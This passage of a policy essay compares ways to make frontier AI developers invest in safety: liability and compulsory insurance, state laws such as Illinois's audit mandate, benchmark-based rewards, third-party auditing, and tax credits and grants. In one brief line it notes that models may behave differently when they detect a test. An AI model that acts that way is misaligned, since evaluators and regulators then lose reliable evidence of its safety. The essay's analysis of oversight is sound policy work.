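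Causation is harder to fix. Van der Merwe and his coauthors give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help and who never learns that AI was involved. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to connect the harm to a developer. Legislatures could change the burden of proof, though some causal chains are too long for any lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a company that pushes its rivals to rush out unsafe models by publishing a powerful one. The company has added to the danger, but no court would make it pay for a rival's accident.

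Liability could also discourage useful products, because developers would bear all the risks of their work without capturing all the benefits. Weil would address this by subsidizing the benefits directly. He also supports prizes and grants for safety research, which developers would underfund even if they paid for all the harm they caused. These proposals are compatible with Arbel's position.

Finally, compulsory insurance is itself a mandate. Under Weil's version, a developer could release its model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money for it to cover itself. He concedes that this is partly regulation in advance. The law would still set only the amount of cover and leave the choice of precautions to the developer and its insurer. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he prefers compulsory insurance to letting developers choose private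 auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital.

However, if no insurer will sell the cover, the requirement becomes a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are already pulling back from AI. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to provide cover as it has for earlier kinds of liability, but those rarely involved losses as large as the ones Weil and Trout have in mind. Trout's forced pool is meant to prevent such a ban, but it would compel insurers as well as developers.

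The political obstacles that lead Arbel to favor rewards apply here too. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Weil also admits that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that American victims could struggle to collect from a foreign company with few assets in the United States.

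## The case for binding rules with incentives as a supplement

Rewards change the behavior only of developers that accept them, and damages deter only developers that could afford to pay them. Supporters of binding rules therefore want government to require a minimum of safety effort from every frontier developer and to reward only effort beyond that minimum. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed the research on voluntary environmental programs and reached a similar conclusion, that such programs are at best a modest supplement to regulation.

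Binding AI rules have support among American politicians, business groups and voters. Illinois governor JB Pritzker wants Congress to require risk assessment, testing and monitoring, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

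### When one developer in ten declines

Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth, which takes less care, has a 5 percent chance. The risks add up to 14 percent. The government offers a reward for joining a demanding safety program. The nine join and cut their risk to 0.1 percent each, while the tenth declines. The sum falls to 5.9 percent, and the tenth developer accounts for about 85 percent of what remains. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks are independent, that chance falls from 13.2 to 5.9 percent.)

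Nine-tenths of the industry joined this program, and every member cut its risk by 90 percent. But spending more on the members would achieve little, because even eliminating their remaining risk would remove only another 0.9 points.

A rule capping every developer's risk at 1 percent would lower the tenth developer's risk by 4 percentage points and leave the other nine unaffected.

| Policy | Each of the nine | The tenth | Sum |
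|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Reward only | 0.1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Rule only | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Rule and reward | 0.1% | 1% | 1.9% |

In this example, the rule does worse than the reward if the government can use only one. To match the reward, a rule would have to hold all ten developers to 0.59 percent. The example therefore supports combining the two, but it does not show that any rule is better than a good reward. Regulators also cannot measure a yearly risk of 1 percent, so a real rule would have to require specific precautions whose effects are less certain.

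### Would the least careful developer stay out?

Careless developers are probably less likely to join, because they have more to change before they qualify and so face higher costs. If a developer is careless because its leaders doubt the danger, they will also see less benefit in joining. The government could offer a larger tax credit, but it would have to give that credit to every developer that qualifies. If nine developers would join for 7 each and the tenth holds out for 30, paying all ten 30 raises the bill from 63 to 300, so adding the tenth developer costs taxpayers 237.

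Governments also tend to attach stricter entry conditions to larger rewards. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which programs with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members. Performance Track, a program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), offered recognition and lighter oversight to facilities that promised to go beyond what the law required. At its peak in 2008, it had about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of potential ones.

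However, the firms that joined such programs were not obviously the careful ones. Coglianese and Nash report that members tended to be larger and to release more toxic chemicals than nonmembers. This does not prove that careless firms joined, since a large factory can pollute more than a small one and still be better run, but it weakens the assumption that a voluntary program attracts only the firms that need it least. One likely reason for the pattern is that heavily regulated firms had the most to gain from lighter oversight. If so, the programs' appeal depended on existing rules.

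The low turnout is also weak evidence about AI, because officials can negotiate individually with ten developers but could never do so with hundreds of thousands of factories. They might well sign up nine or all ten. But the coverage argument still holds if even one dangerous developer refuses, or joins and later leaves.

### A cost that rivals share

Binding rules can also make safety cheaper for developers. Suppose ten developers compete, and an extra month of testing costs each of them $100 million in staff time and idle equipment. A developer that tests while its rivals release loses another $400 million in sales. A reward would have to cover nearly all of the $500 million, even if all ten were ready to join, because any one of them could back out and take customers from the nine still testing. If a rule delays all ten, customers have no faster rival to switch to, and the cost to each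 developer falls to $100 million.

This helps explain why a developer might ask for regulation. In the first section's example, each of the ten developers gained 20 if all of them adopted the safety measure but lost 7 by adopting it alone. A purely selfish developer in that position should want a law that binds everyone, including itself.

OpenAI called for binding rules on September 9, 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of how far AI has automated AI research. The rules would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier.

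A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned in a letter to California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By September 2026 it had backed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane says the company reconsidered some other state bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Developers could also support rules for a less attractive self-interested reason, to hold back competitors. When OpenAI asked California to tighten its AI safety law in August, Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion that developers want a "regulatory moat." Compliance costs that OpenAI would barely notice could seriously burden a challenger just large enough for the rules to apply. Either motive could lead a company to call for rules, so the details of its proposals are better evidence of its motive than its support for regulation in general.

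On those details, the mandatory testing proposed in OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) is weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that developers would have to submit models to a federal evaluator before release, but the evaluator could not block the release. A developer could also release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline.

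### Paying firms not to cause harm

Another objection to rewards is that the public should not have to pay companies to avoid harming it. Governments do not pay drivers to stop at red lights. Subsidizing a developer's own precautions implies that the developer is entitled to endanger the public unless the public pays it not to.

Such payments can also reward the wrong firms. If the government paid for each point of risk removed, a developer that went from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would earn more than five times as much as one that started at 1 percent. Developers that expected the scheme would have a reason to delay cheap precautions until it began. The government could instead pay the same amount to every developer that reached 0.1 percent, but then it would also pay firms that were already there. Either way, the subsidy makes building dangerous models more profitable, which could attract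 new developers who each add some risk.

This objection is much weaker against paying for published safety research, which rivals can use too. Arbel's tax credit mainly pays for such research. The objection applies more directly to rewards for a company's own precautions, which a government could simply require.

Rewards may also be hard to remove. If ten developers equally share $1 billion a year in tax credits, each stands to lose $100 million a year if Congress repeals them. The same credits cost 150 million taxpayers an average of less than $7 each. By Olson's logic, only the developers will lobby. Coglianese and Nash also worry that voluntary programs take pressure off politicians to regulate, though they do not present this as an established effect. Mandates create constituencies too, since an annual audit requirement gives auditors a reason to defend audits whether or not the audits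 improve safety.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois went further than other states in requiring outside checks when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois followed California and New York in regulating frontier developers, but was the first state to require independent audits of their compliance. Illinois will require an audit every year, while New York requires only one, once a developer grows large enough for its law to apply, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

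The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

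The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A large developer must accept these duties to keep operating a frontier model in Illinois, so the law covers developers that might not join a voluntary program. It does much less to set a standard of care, because each developer writes its own framework and the Act sets no maximum level of risk. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements and followed its framework. The tenth developer could write a lax framework, follow it and pass its audit without reducing its 5 percent risk.

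The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and each later violation costs at most $3 million. A developer may worry more about a damaging public report.

The Illinois General Assembly also had a reward-based alternative before it, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill, introduced in February, offered developers protection from liability for harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol.

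A federal law could supply some of what Illinois left out. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to a summary published in July (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes its Democratic sponsor is making.

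### Rules that fix the wrong practice

Arbel's main reply is that nobody yet knows which precautions should be compulsory. A mistaken rule would also affect every developer at once. In the example, if a required test took the nine careful developers' staff away from better work and raised each developer's risk from 1 to 1.5 percent, it would add 4.5 points of risk in total. That is more than the 4 points saved by bringing the tenth developer down to 1 percent.

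Legislators can reduce this danger by leaving the choice of precautions to developers, as Illinois did, but this also lets a developer adopt a lax framework. Letting a regulator update the requirements is a better compromise if the regulator can keep up. The record in cybersecurity is discouraging. Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology says that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

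Federal law could also stop states from correcting mistakes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed three-year limit on new state rules.

Auditing is immature too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The first is the most that current practice achieves, and it relies heavily on what the company tells auditors. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Mandatory audits in 2028 may therefore be more reliable at catching disorganized developers than dishonest ones.

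Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and that the supply of competent auditors has to grow quickly. California has started to address the supply of auditors with a state registry and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Incentives could also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government contracts and legally protecting auditors and researchers who act in good faith.

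### Developers outside the rules

Size thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, but they leave gaps. In Illinois, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents, but it needs no risk framework or audit. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's July summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

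Other developers are abroad. A state can regulate foreign companies that do business within its borders, but it has little power over a developer that releases a model from another country and has no local assets. Lehane expects models developed around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models.

If the law cannot reach the tenth developer, the coverage argument for a domestic mandate fails. The 1 percent rule would leave the total at 14 percent, while the reward for the other nine would still cut it to 5.9 percent. A rule that slowed the nine could even send customers to the tenth. Lehane proposes seeking compatible international standards, including shared conditions for slowing or stopping development, but the governments whose developers they restrain would have to agree to them.

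## Whether a reward can be tied to safety effort that regulators cannot see

Rewards and rules both depend on someone outside the company finding out what a developer did about safety, and much safety work leaves little trace. A regulator can count the people on a safety team but will find it much harder to tell whether they spent the month looking for a model's worst failures or refining a test it already passes. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the government) wants effort from an agent (the developer) but sees only an imperfect signal of it.

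### Paying on an imperfect signal

The usual remedy is to pay according to the signal:

payment = fixed sum + rate × measured result

The measured result reflects both effort and luck. A higher reward rate encourages more effort, but it also makes the agent's income depend more on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The noisier the measurement, the lower the best rate. If the agent has only one task, it is usually still worth tying some reward to a poor measure.

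Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that this conclusion can fail when the agent has several tasks. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drop what the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

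When the agent has one measured task and one that nobody can measure, the formula for the best rate is, in words:

best rate = (value of measured work − displacement × value of unmeasured work) ÷ (1 + a penalty for noise)

"Value" is what one more unit of work is worth to the principal. "Displacement" is how much unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work.

For example, an extra hour spent on a safety test might be worth $100 to the public and take half an hour away from unmeasured safety work. If the unmeasured work is worth $120 an hour, the best reward is $40 for each hour of test work, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the unmeasured work is worth $200 an hour, the best reward is zero. If it is worth more than that, the government should discourage work on the test, even though that work is useful in itself.

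A reward for test results can also increase other safety work instead of displacing it. If engineers build a tool for the test that speeds up their other investigations, the government should pay more for test results than it would if the two tasks were unrelated.

### Ten engineers

A developer has ten safety engineers. Five work on a benchmark, a standard test that gives each model a score. The other five do work that produces no score, such as looking for undescribed kinds of failure. In this illustration, safety is the square root of the product of the number of engineers in each group, so it starts at √(5 × 5) = 5.

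The government then offers a reward for the benchmark score, and the developer moves four engineers to work on the benchmark. This raises benchmark staffing by 80 percent but lowers safety by 40 percent, to √(9 × 1) = 3. A regulator who sees only the score will think the policy worked.

Because of the square root, neither kind of work can fully replace the other. If safety were the average of the two numbers, it would be 5 both before and after the move. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption when they show that, if the unmeasured task is essential, the principal should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the agent doesn't mind risk.

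The harm also depends on the team staying at ten. If the reward led the developer to hire ten more engineers and split the team 18 to 2, safety would be 6, which is above the original 5 but below the 10 that an even split would give. At this nine-to-one ratio, the team has to grow to 17 before safety exceeds 5. A benchmark reward is therefore most dangerous when good safety researchers are hard to hire, because the developer then has to take them from other safety work.

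The fixed-wage result applies less well to developers than to teachers. In the model, the agent will do some work without a bonus and divide it however the principal asks. A developer that received a flat subsidy might spend it on capability rather than safety.

One of the two other remedies Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is for an employer to restrict competing activities. They find this most useful when performance in the main job is hard to measure. In AI, their finding favors binding rules, such as a limit on how quickly a developer can release new models. Under that limit, the developer would give up less by keeping engineers on unmeasured safety work.

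An employer can also give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the measured task does not draw effort away from the unmeasured one. A government could pay outside laboratories for test results and use grants to fund open-ended research at developers. Separating two teams inside one company would be less effective, since managers can move staff between them.

### What a government could pay for

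A government that wants to reward safety effort has five main things it could pay on.

| Basis for the reward | What the government sees | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Accounts and payroll | Relabel other research as safety work |
| Process | Records of required steps | Complete the steps but ignore what they reveal |
| Test results | Benchmark scores | Train on the test, report only good results, or build a more capable model |
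| Audited practice | An outside expert's report | Choose a lenient auditor, or show only the best-run system |
| Incidents | Reported harm and near misses | Look less hard for problems, or report fewer |

Spending is the easiest of these to verify but the least informative about safety. Process is a little more informative, but like the Illinois law, it works poorly when frameworks are lax.

Incidents are closest to what the public cares about, but catastrophes are too rare to guide payments. With a $100 million bonus for each year without a catastrophe, a developer with a 5 percent yearly risk would expect to receive $95 million a year. Cutting the risk to 1 percent would raise the expected bonus by only $4 million. The government would also be slow to learn how risky a developer is, because one with a 5 percent yearly risk has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

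Smaller incidents happen more often, but the developer is usually the first to know about them. A bonus for reporting few incidents would penalize the company that looks hardest for them. Paying for prompt and complete reports would avoid this, though it would reward candor rather than safety.

Test results and audits look more promising, and both have been the subject of detailed research.

### Safety scores that track capability

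A government that pays for benchmark scores needs to know what the benchmarks measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most across the models, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in those results. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

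A correlation of 100 percent would mean that a more capable model always ranked as safer, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to rank as less safe. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
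|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Useful for research on supervising very capable models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automated attacks on its safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

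Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer can therefore present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, a practice called "safetywashing". The paper attributes it to companies' public relations, researchers tailoring grant applications, and a habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety research. A government reward would strengthen the first two motives.

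A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. People are better off, for example, with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. But a developer that builds a more capable model will probably get this improvement anyway, so a reward for it would produce little additional safety. Ren and colleagues likewise advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

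A different problem arises when benchmark scores fall as models become more capable. The weakest models do best on the biosecurity benchmark because they have the least knowledge, so a reward based only on the score would go to models too weak to be dangerous. The government would have to base the reward on how much better a model scores than others of similar capability.

Ren and colleagues doubt that adjustments like this will last. Early research on whether image-recognition systems could handle corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting scores on a part of a bias benchmark that its creators included only for comparison, and that had a 77 percent correlation with capability. A formula written into tax law would be harder to abandon than an academic convention, but someone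 would still have to choose the right formula.

The choice of measure can matter more than the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy across the chat models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20 percent. A certification scheme that used the Brier score to reward calibration would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

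Arbel would base certification for his buyer credit on properties such as resistance to adversarial inputs, those designed to make a model fail. How closely measured resistance tracks capability again depends on the test. An older test built from deliberately tricky questions had an 82 percent correlation with capability, while three tests of newer attacks on safeguards had negative correlations. Arbel also lists the interpretability of a model's reasoning, but Ren and colleagues left the related field of transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

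These correlations come from models available in 2024, and newer training methods may have changed them. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks regularly, and they stress that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Brundage and colleagues, reviewing outside assessments of AI as of December 2025, point to further problems: poor-quality benchmarks, test material that leaks into training data, and doubts about whether tests measure what they are meant to. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

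### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Auditors can examine things that no benchmark covers, but a reward based on their reports is reliable only if the auditors are honest. The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the plants choose and pay.

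Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system that changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
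- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within about ten days. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost much more, so probably many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

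Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while backchecks found that 59 percent were. Auditors placed most of their readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from the incentives, not just from more honest firms taking part. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

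Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot establish which mattered most. They report non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

Gujarat's rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. False reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors. AI laws that ban conflicts of interest but let the developer choose the auditor could fail in the same way. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the findings may still expect to lose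 future work after an unfavorable report.

Plants also had a reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. If an honest report had led to no penalty or loss of a reward, plants would have had much less reason to clean up.

Gujarat's audit method would be harder to apply to AI for two reasons. A second team can measure the same smokestack and get a comparable number, but no instrument measures how carefully a developer looks for unknown dangers. Repeating a developer's safety test would catch a false score, but it would not show that the test was worth running. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, while few organizations can assess a frontier developer, so random assignment would do less to keep auditors independent. Central payment of auditors and repeat testing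 would be easier to copy than random assignment.

### What AI auditors could see

Brundage and colleagues define their four assurance levels partly by what an auditor can examine. The table gives a simplified version.

| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months of testing from outside, plus some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice; deliberate concealment |
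| 2 | Months of work, with deeper model access, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its compute, and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Most corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
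| 4 | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The paper projected in January 2026 that the second level would be feasible by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. It estimates that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Even $5 million is only 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois law requires to have an audit, so cost is a smaller obstacle than access and method.

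A reward for safety effort makes little sense below the second level of auditing, because auditors at the first level largely take the company's word for what it does. At the second level, auditors could check compute records to see whether a company had kept a promise of compute like the one OpenAI made to its safety team, without having to judge the research itself.

The multitask problem remains even with wider access, because auditors also have limited time. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is best documented instead of what is most dangerous. A developer rewarded for a clean audit of its main product could assign its best engineers to that product and neglect an internal model with broader permissions. It could also secure its public service but leave the model itself exposed to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company.

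An audit can also go out of date when a developer relaxes a filter or gives a model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want certification to lapse or drop to a lower level when such changes undermine its assumptions. A government could suspend the reward at the same time, so that developers could not collect it for safeguards they had removed.

They also recommend two measures that resemble the Gujarat reforms: creating a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the US regulator of accounting firms, and moving away from having audited companies pay their auditors. They would require the second measure at the third level. California's new standards for auditor independence address part of the same concern. Regulators would also need the full reports, since the versions that developers publish may omit the details that justify a reward.

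Some effort would stay hidden even if auditors had complete access. An auditor can confirm that a safety team received its compute and ran the experiments it reported, but can't easily tell whether the team chose the most important questions or avoided the ones most likely to delay a release. Interviews and internal messages would help, but judging what a team failed to investigate requires an expert who could have thought of it independently.

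This favors a flat reward for passing a broad audit over a payment for each benchmark point. If passing required the equivalent of five engineers on the benchmark, the developer in the earlier example would earn nothing more by moving a sixth engineer to it, so the reward would not pull the other five away from unmeasured work. It also would not give them a reason to do that work well.

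## Whether tax credits, grants and public compute buy additional safety research

Even if a government could recognize good safety research, it might waste money paying for work that developers had already planned. No government has yet run a tax credit for AI safety, so the best evidence on whether incentives produce additional research comes from ordinary research and development (R&D), mostly at firms far smaller than a frontier developer.

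### How each tool pays

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on a safety team and pays corporate tax at 21 percent. Deducting the spending from its taxable income saves it $21 million, so the team costs $79 million after tax. A 25 percent research credit takes another $25 million off the tax bill, which lowers the cost to $54 million if the firm also keeps the full deduction.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal proposal, would instead let companies deduct an additional 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary. A company with a $100 million safety research payroll would save $10.5 million. A company with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit from either tool unless the government pays out the unused part in cash.

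With a matched grant, the government might add a dollar for every dollar a developer spends on an approved project. A $10 million project would then cost the developer $5 million. The match changes the decision only if the project is worth between $5 million and $10 million to the developer.

A compute allocation gives the recipient time on state-funded machines. Developers with their own chips can easily undo its effect. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 5 for safety, and receives 3 more that it may use only for safety. It can move 3 units of safety work onto the public machines and use the freed units for capability research. Safety still gets 5 units, and capability research gets 98 instead of 95. An allocation of 8 units would force at least some new safety work if the developer used it all, because it exceeds the 5 units already used for safety.

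Prizes pay only for results. A developer with a 20 percent chance of winning a $50 million prize would win $10 million on average, but it has to fund the work first, so prizes suit rich companies better than university laboratories.

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, at a set price, if someone builds one that meets a specification. Several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A government could make a similar promise for software that reliably detects hidden behavior in AI models. It would pay nothing if nobody succeeded, but it would have to define success in advance, which is hard because much of safety is difficult to measure.

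### What tax relief bought in Britain

Some of the strongest evidence that tax relief produces new research comes from a British reform in 2008. Britain already gave smaller companies more generous R&D relief, and the reform raised the asset limit for a "smaller" company from €43 million to €86 million. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compares firms just below the new limit with firms just above it. It uses their assets in 2007, when companies still had little reason to stay under that limit.

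R&D more than doubled at the firms below the limit, and their patenting rose by about 60 percent. The rise in patenting is evidence that the firms did more than relabel old spending as R&D, since relabeling would not have produced new inventions to patent.

Spending rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research. Frontier developers would probably respond less, because the firms near the limit were fairly small and many had trouble raising money, especially during the financial crisis. Among firms without that problem, spending rose by only about 1.3 percent for the same fall in cost. In the published version, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) attribute the large effects to firms that were short of money. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026), which studies companies that collaborate on research, also finds that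 smaller, less central firms tend to respond more directly to R&D tax incentives.

Even a response of 1.3 would be useful. If the developer in the example responded this strongly, the credit would raise its safety budget from $100 million to about $165 million. The government would give up $41 million in tax, so each dollar of lost revenue would add about $1.60 to safety spending. This is close to the study's estimate for large British companies, about £1.50 of research for each £1 of tax relief, although that estimate is based on an assumed response of 1.1, not a measured one.

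Research may grow less than spending. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, developers may use the credit to outbid one another for the same people. If costs rose 20 percent, the $65 million increase in spending would buy only about $37 million of additional work at the old prices. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay for scientists could offset part of the benefit they found.

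The British tax relief also had no detectable effect on whether a firm did research at all. It mainly increased research at firms that already did some. A safety credit might therefore enlarge existing safety teams but do little to persuade developers without a safety team to create one.

In technology fields with fewer than about 200 firms, the extra R&D also raised patenting at similar firms, by about 40 percent as much as at the firm that did the research. There was no clear effect in larger fields, where one company's influence is harder to detect. AI safety is a small field, so a developer's extra research could help its rivals considerably if it publishes the results.

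### Grants work best for firms that need them

The US Small Business Innovation Research program gives grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees. At the Energy Department, officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) uses these rankings to compare applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, drawing on data from more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

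Companies first compete for a small award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013. Winning one raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 percent. The National Academies, describing an earlier version of Howell's work, report an increase of at least 30 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Winning also increased a firm's employment by about 19 percent. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reports that the award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, which suggests that the grants attracted private money instead of replacing it.

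Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. This larger grant roughly doubled citation-weighted patents, which was a much smaller effect per dollar than the first grant had, and it had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. Too few companies applied at this stage for Howell to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so if the winners were better companies to begin with, the patent result overstates the grant's effect.

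Part of the explanation is who applied. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the larger grant, and that a disproportionate number of these had already raised venture capital. Seven companies also submitted more than 50 applications each, and every previous award reduced a new award's effect on patents by 20 percent. Public money seems to displace private investment among larger firms that win many grants.

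For AI safety, this favors small grants to new groups that can't easily raise money elsewhere. Frontier developers are more established and can raise money more easily. However, patents, jobs and venture capital measure commercial success, and a valuable safety result might produce none of them.

How an agency writes its call for proposals also matters. The US Air Force ran competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, alongside open competitions where firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and her coauthors found that winning an open competition increased patenting, venture investment and the military's adoption of the technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. Open calls may also suit AI safety because officials may have overlooked some dangers, though agencies would still need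 reviewers who could distinguish good proposals from fashionable ones.

### How much of the spending is real

China's InnoCom program lowers the corporate tax rate for companies whose R&D exceeds a set share of revenue. After 2008, the threshold was 3 percent for large firms and 6 percent for small ones, and qualifying firms paid 15 percent instead of the standard 25.

A hypothetical large company has 1 billion yuan in revenue, 100 million in taxable profit, and R&D equal to 2.8 percent of revenue. If it reports another 2 million yuan of R&D, bringing the total to 3 percent of revenue, it saves about 10 million yuan in tax. The saving is the same whether it hires scientists or reclassifies 2 million yuan of office expenses as R&D.

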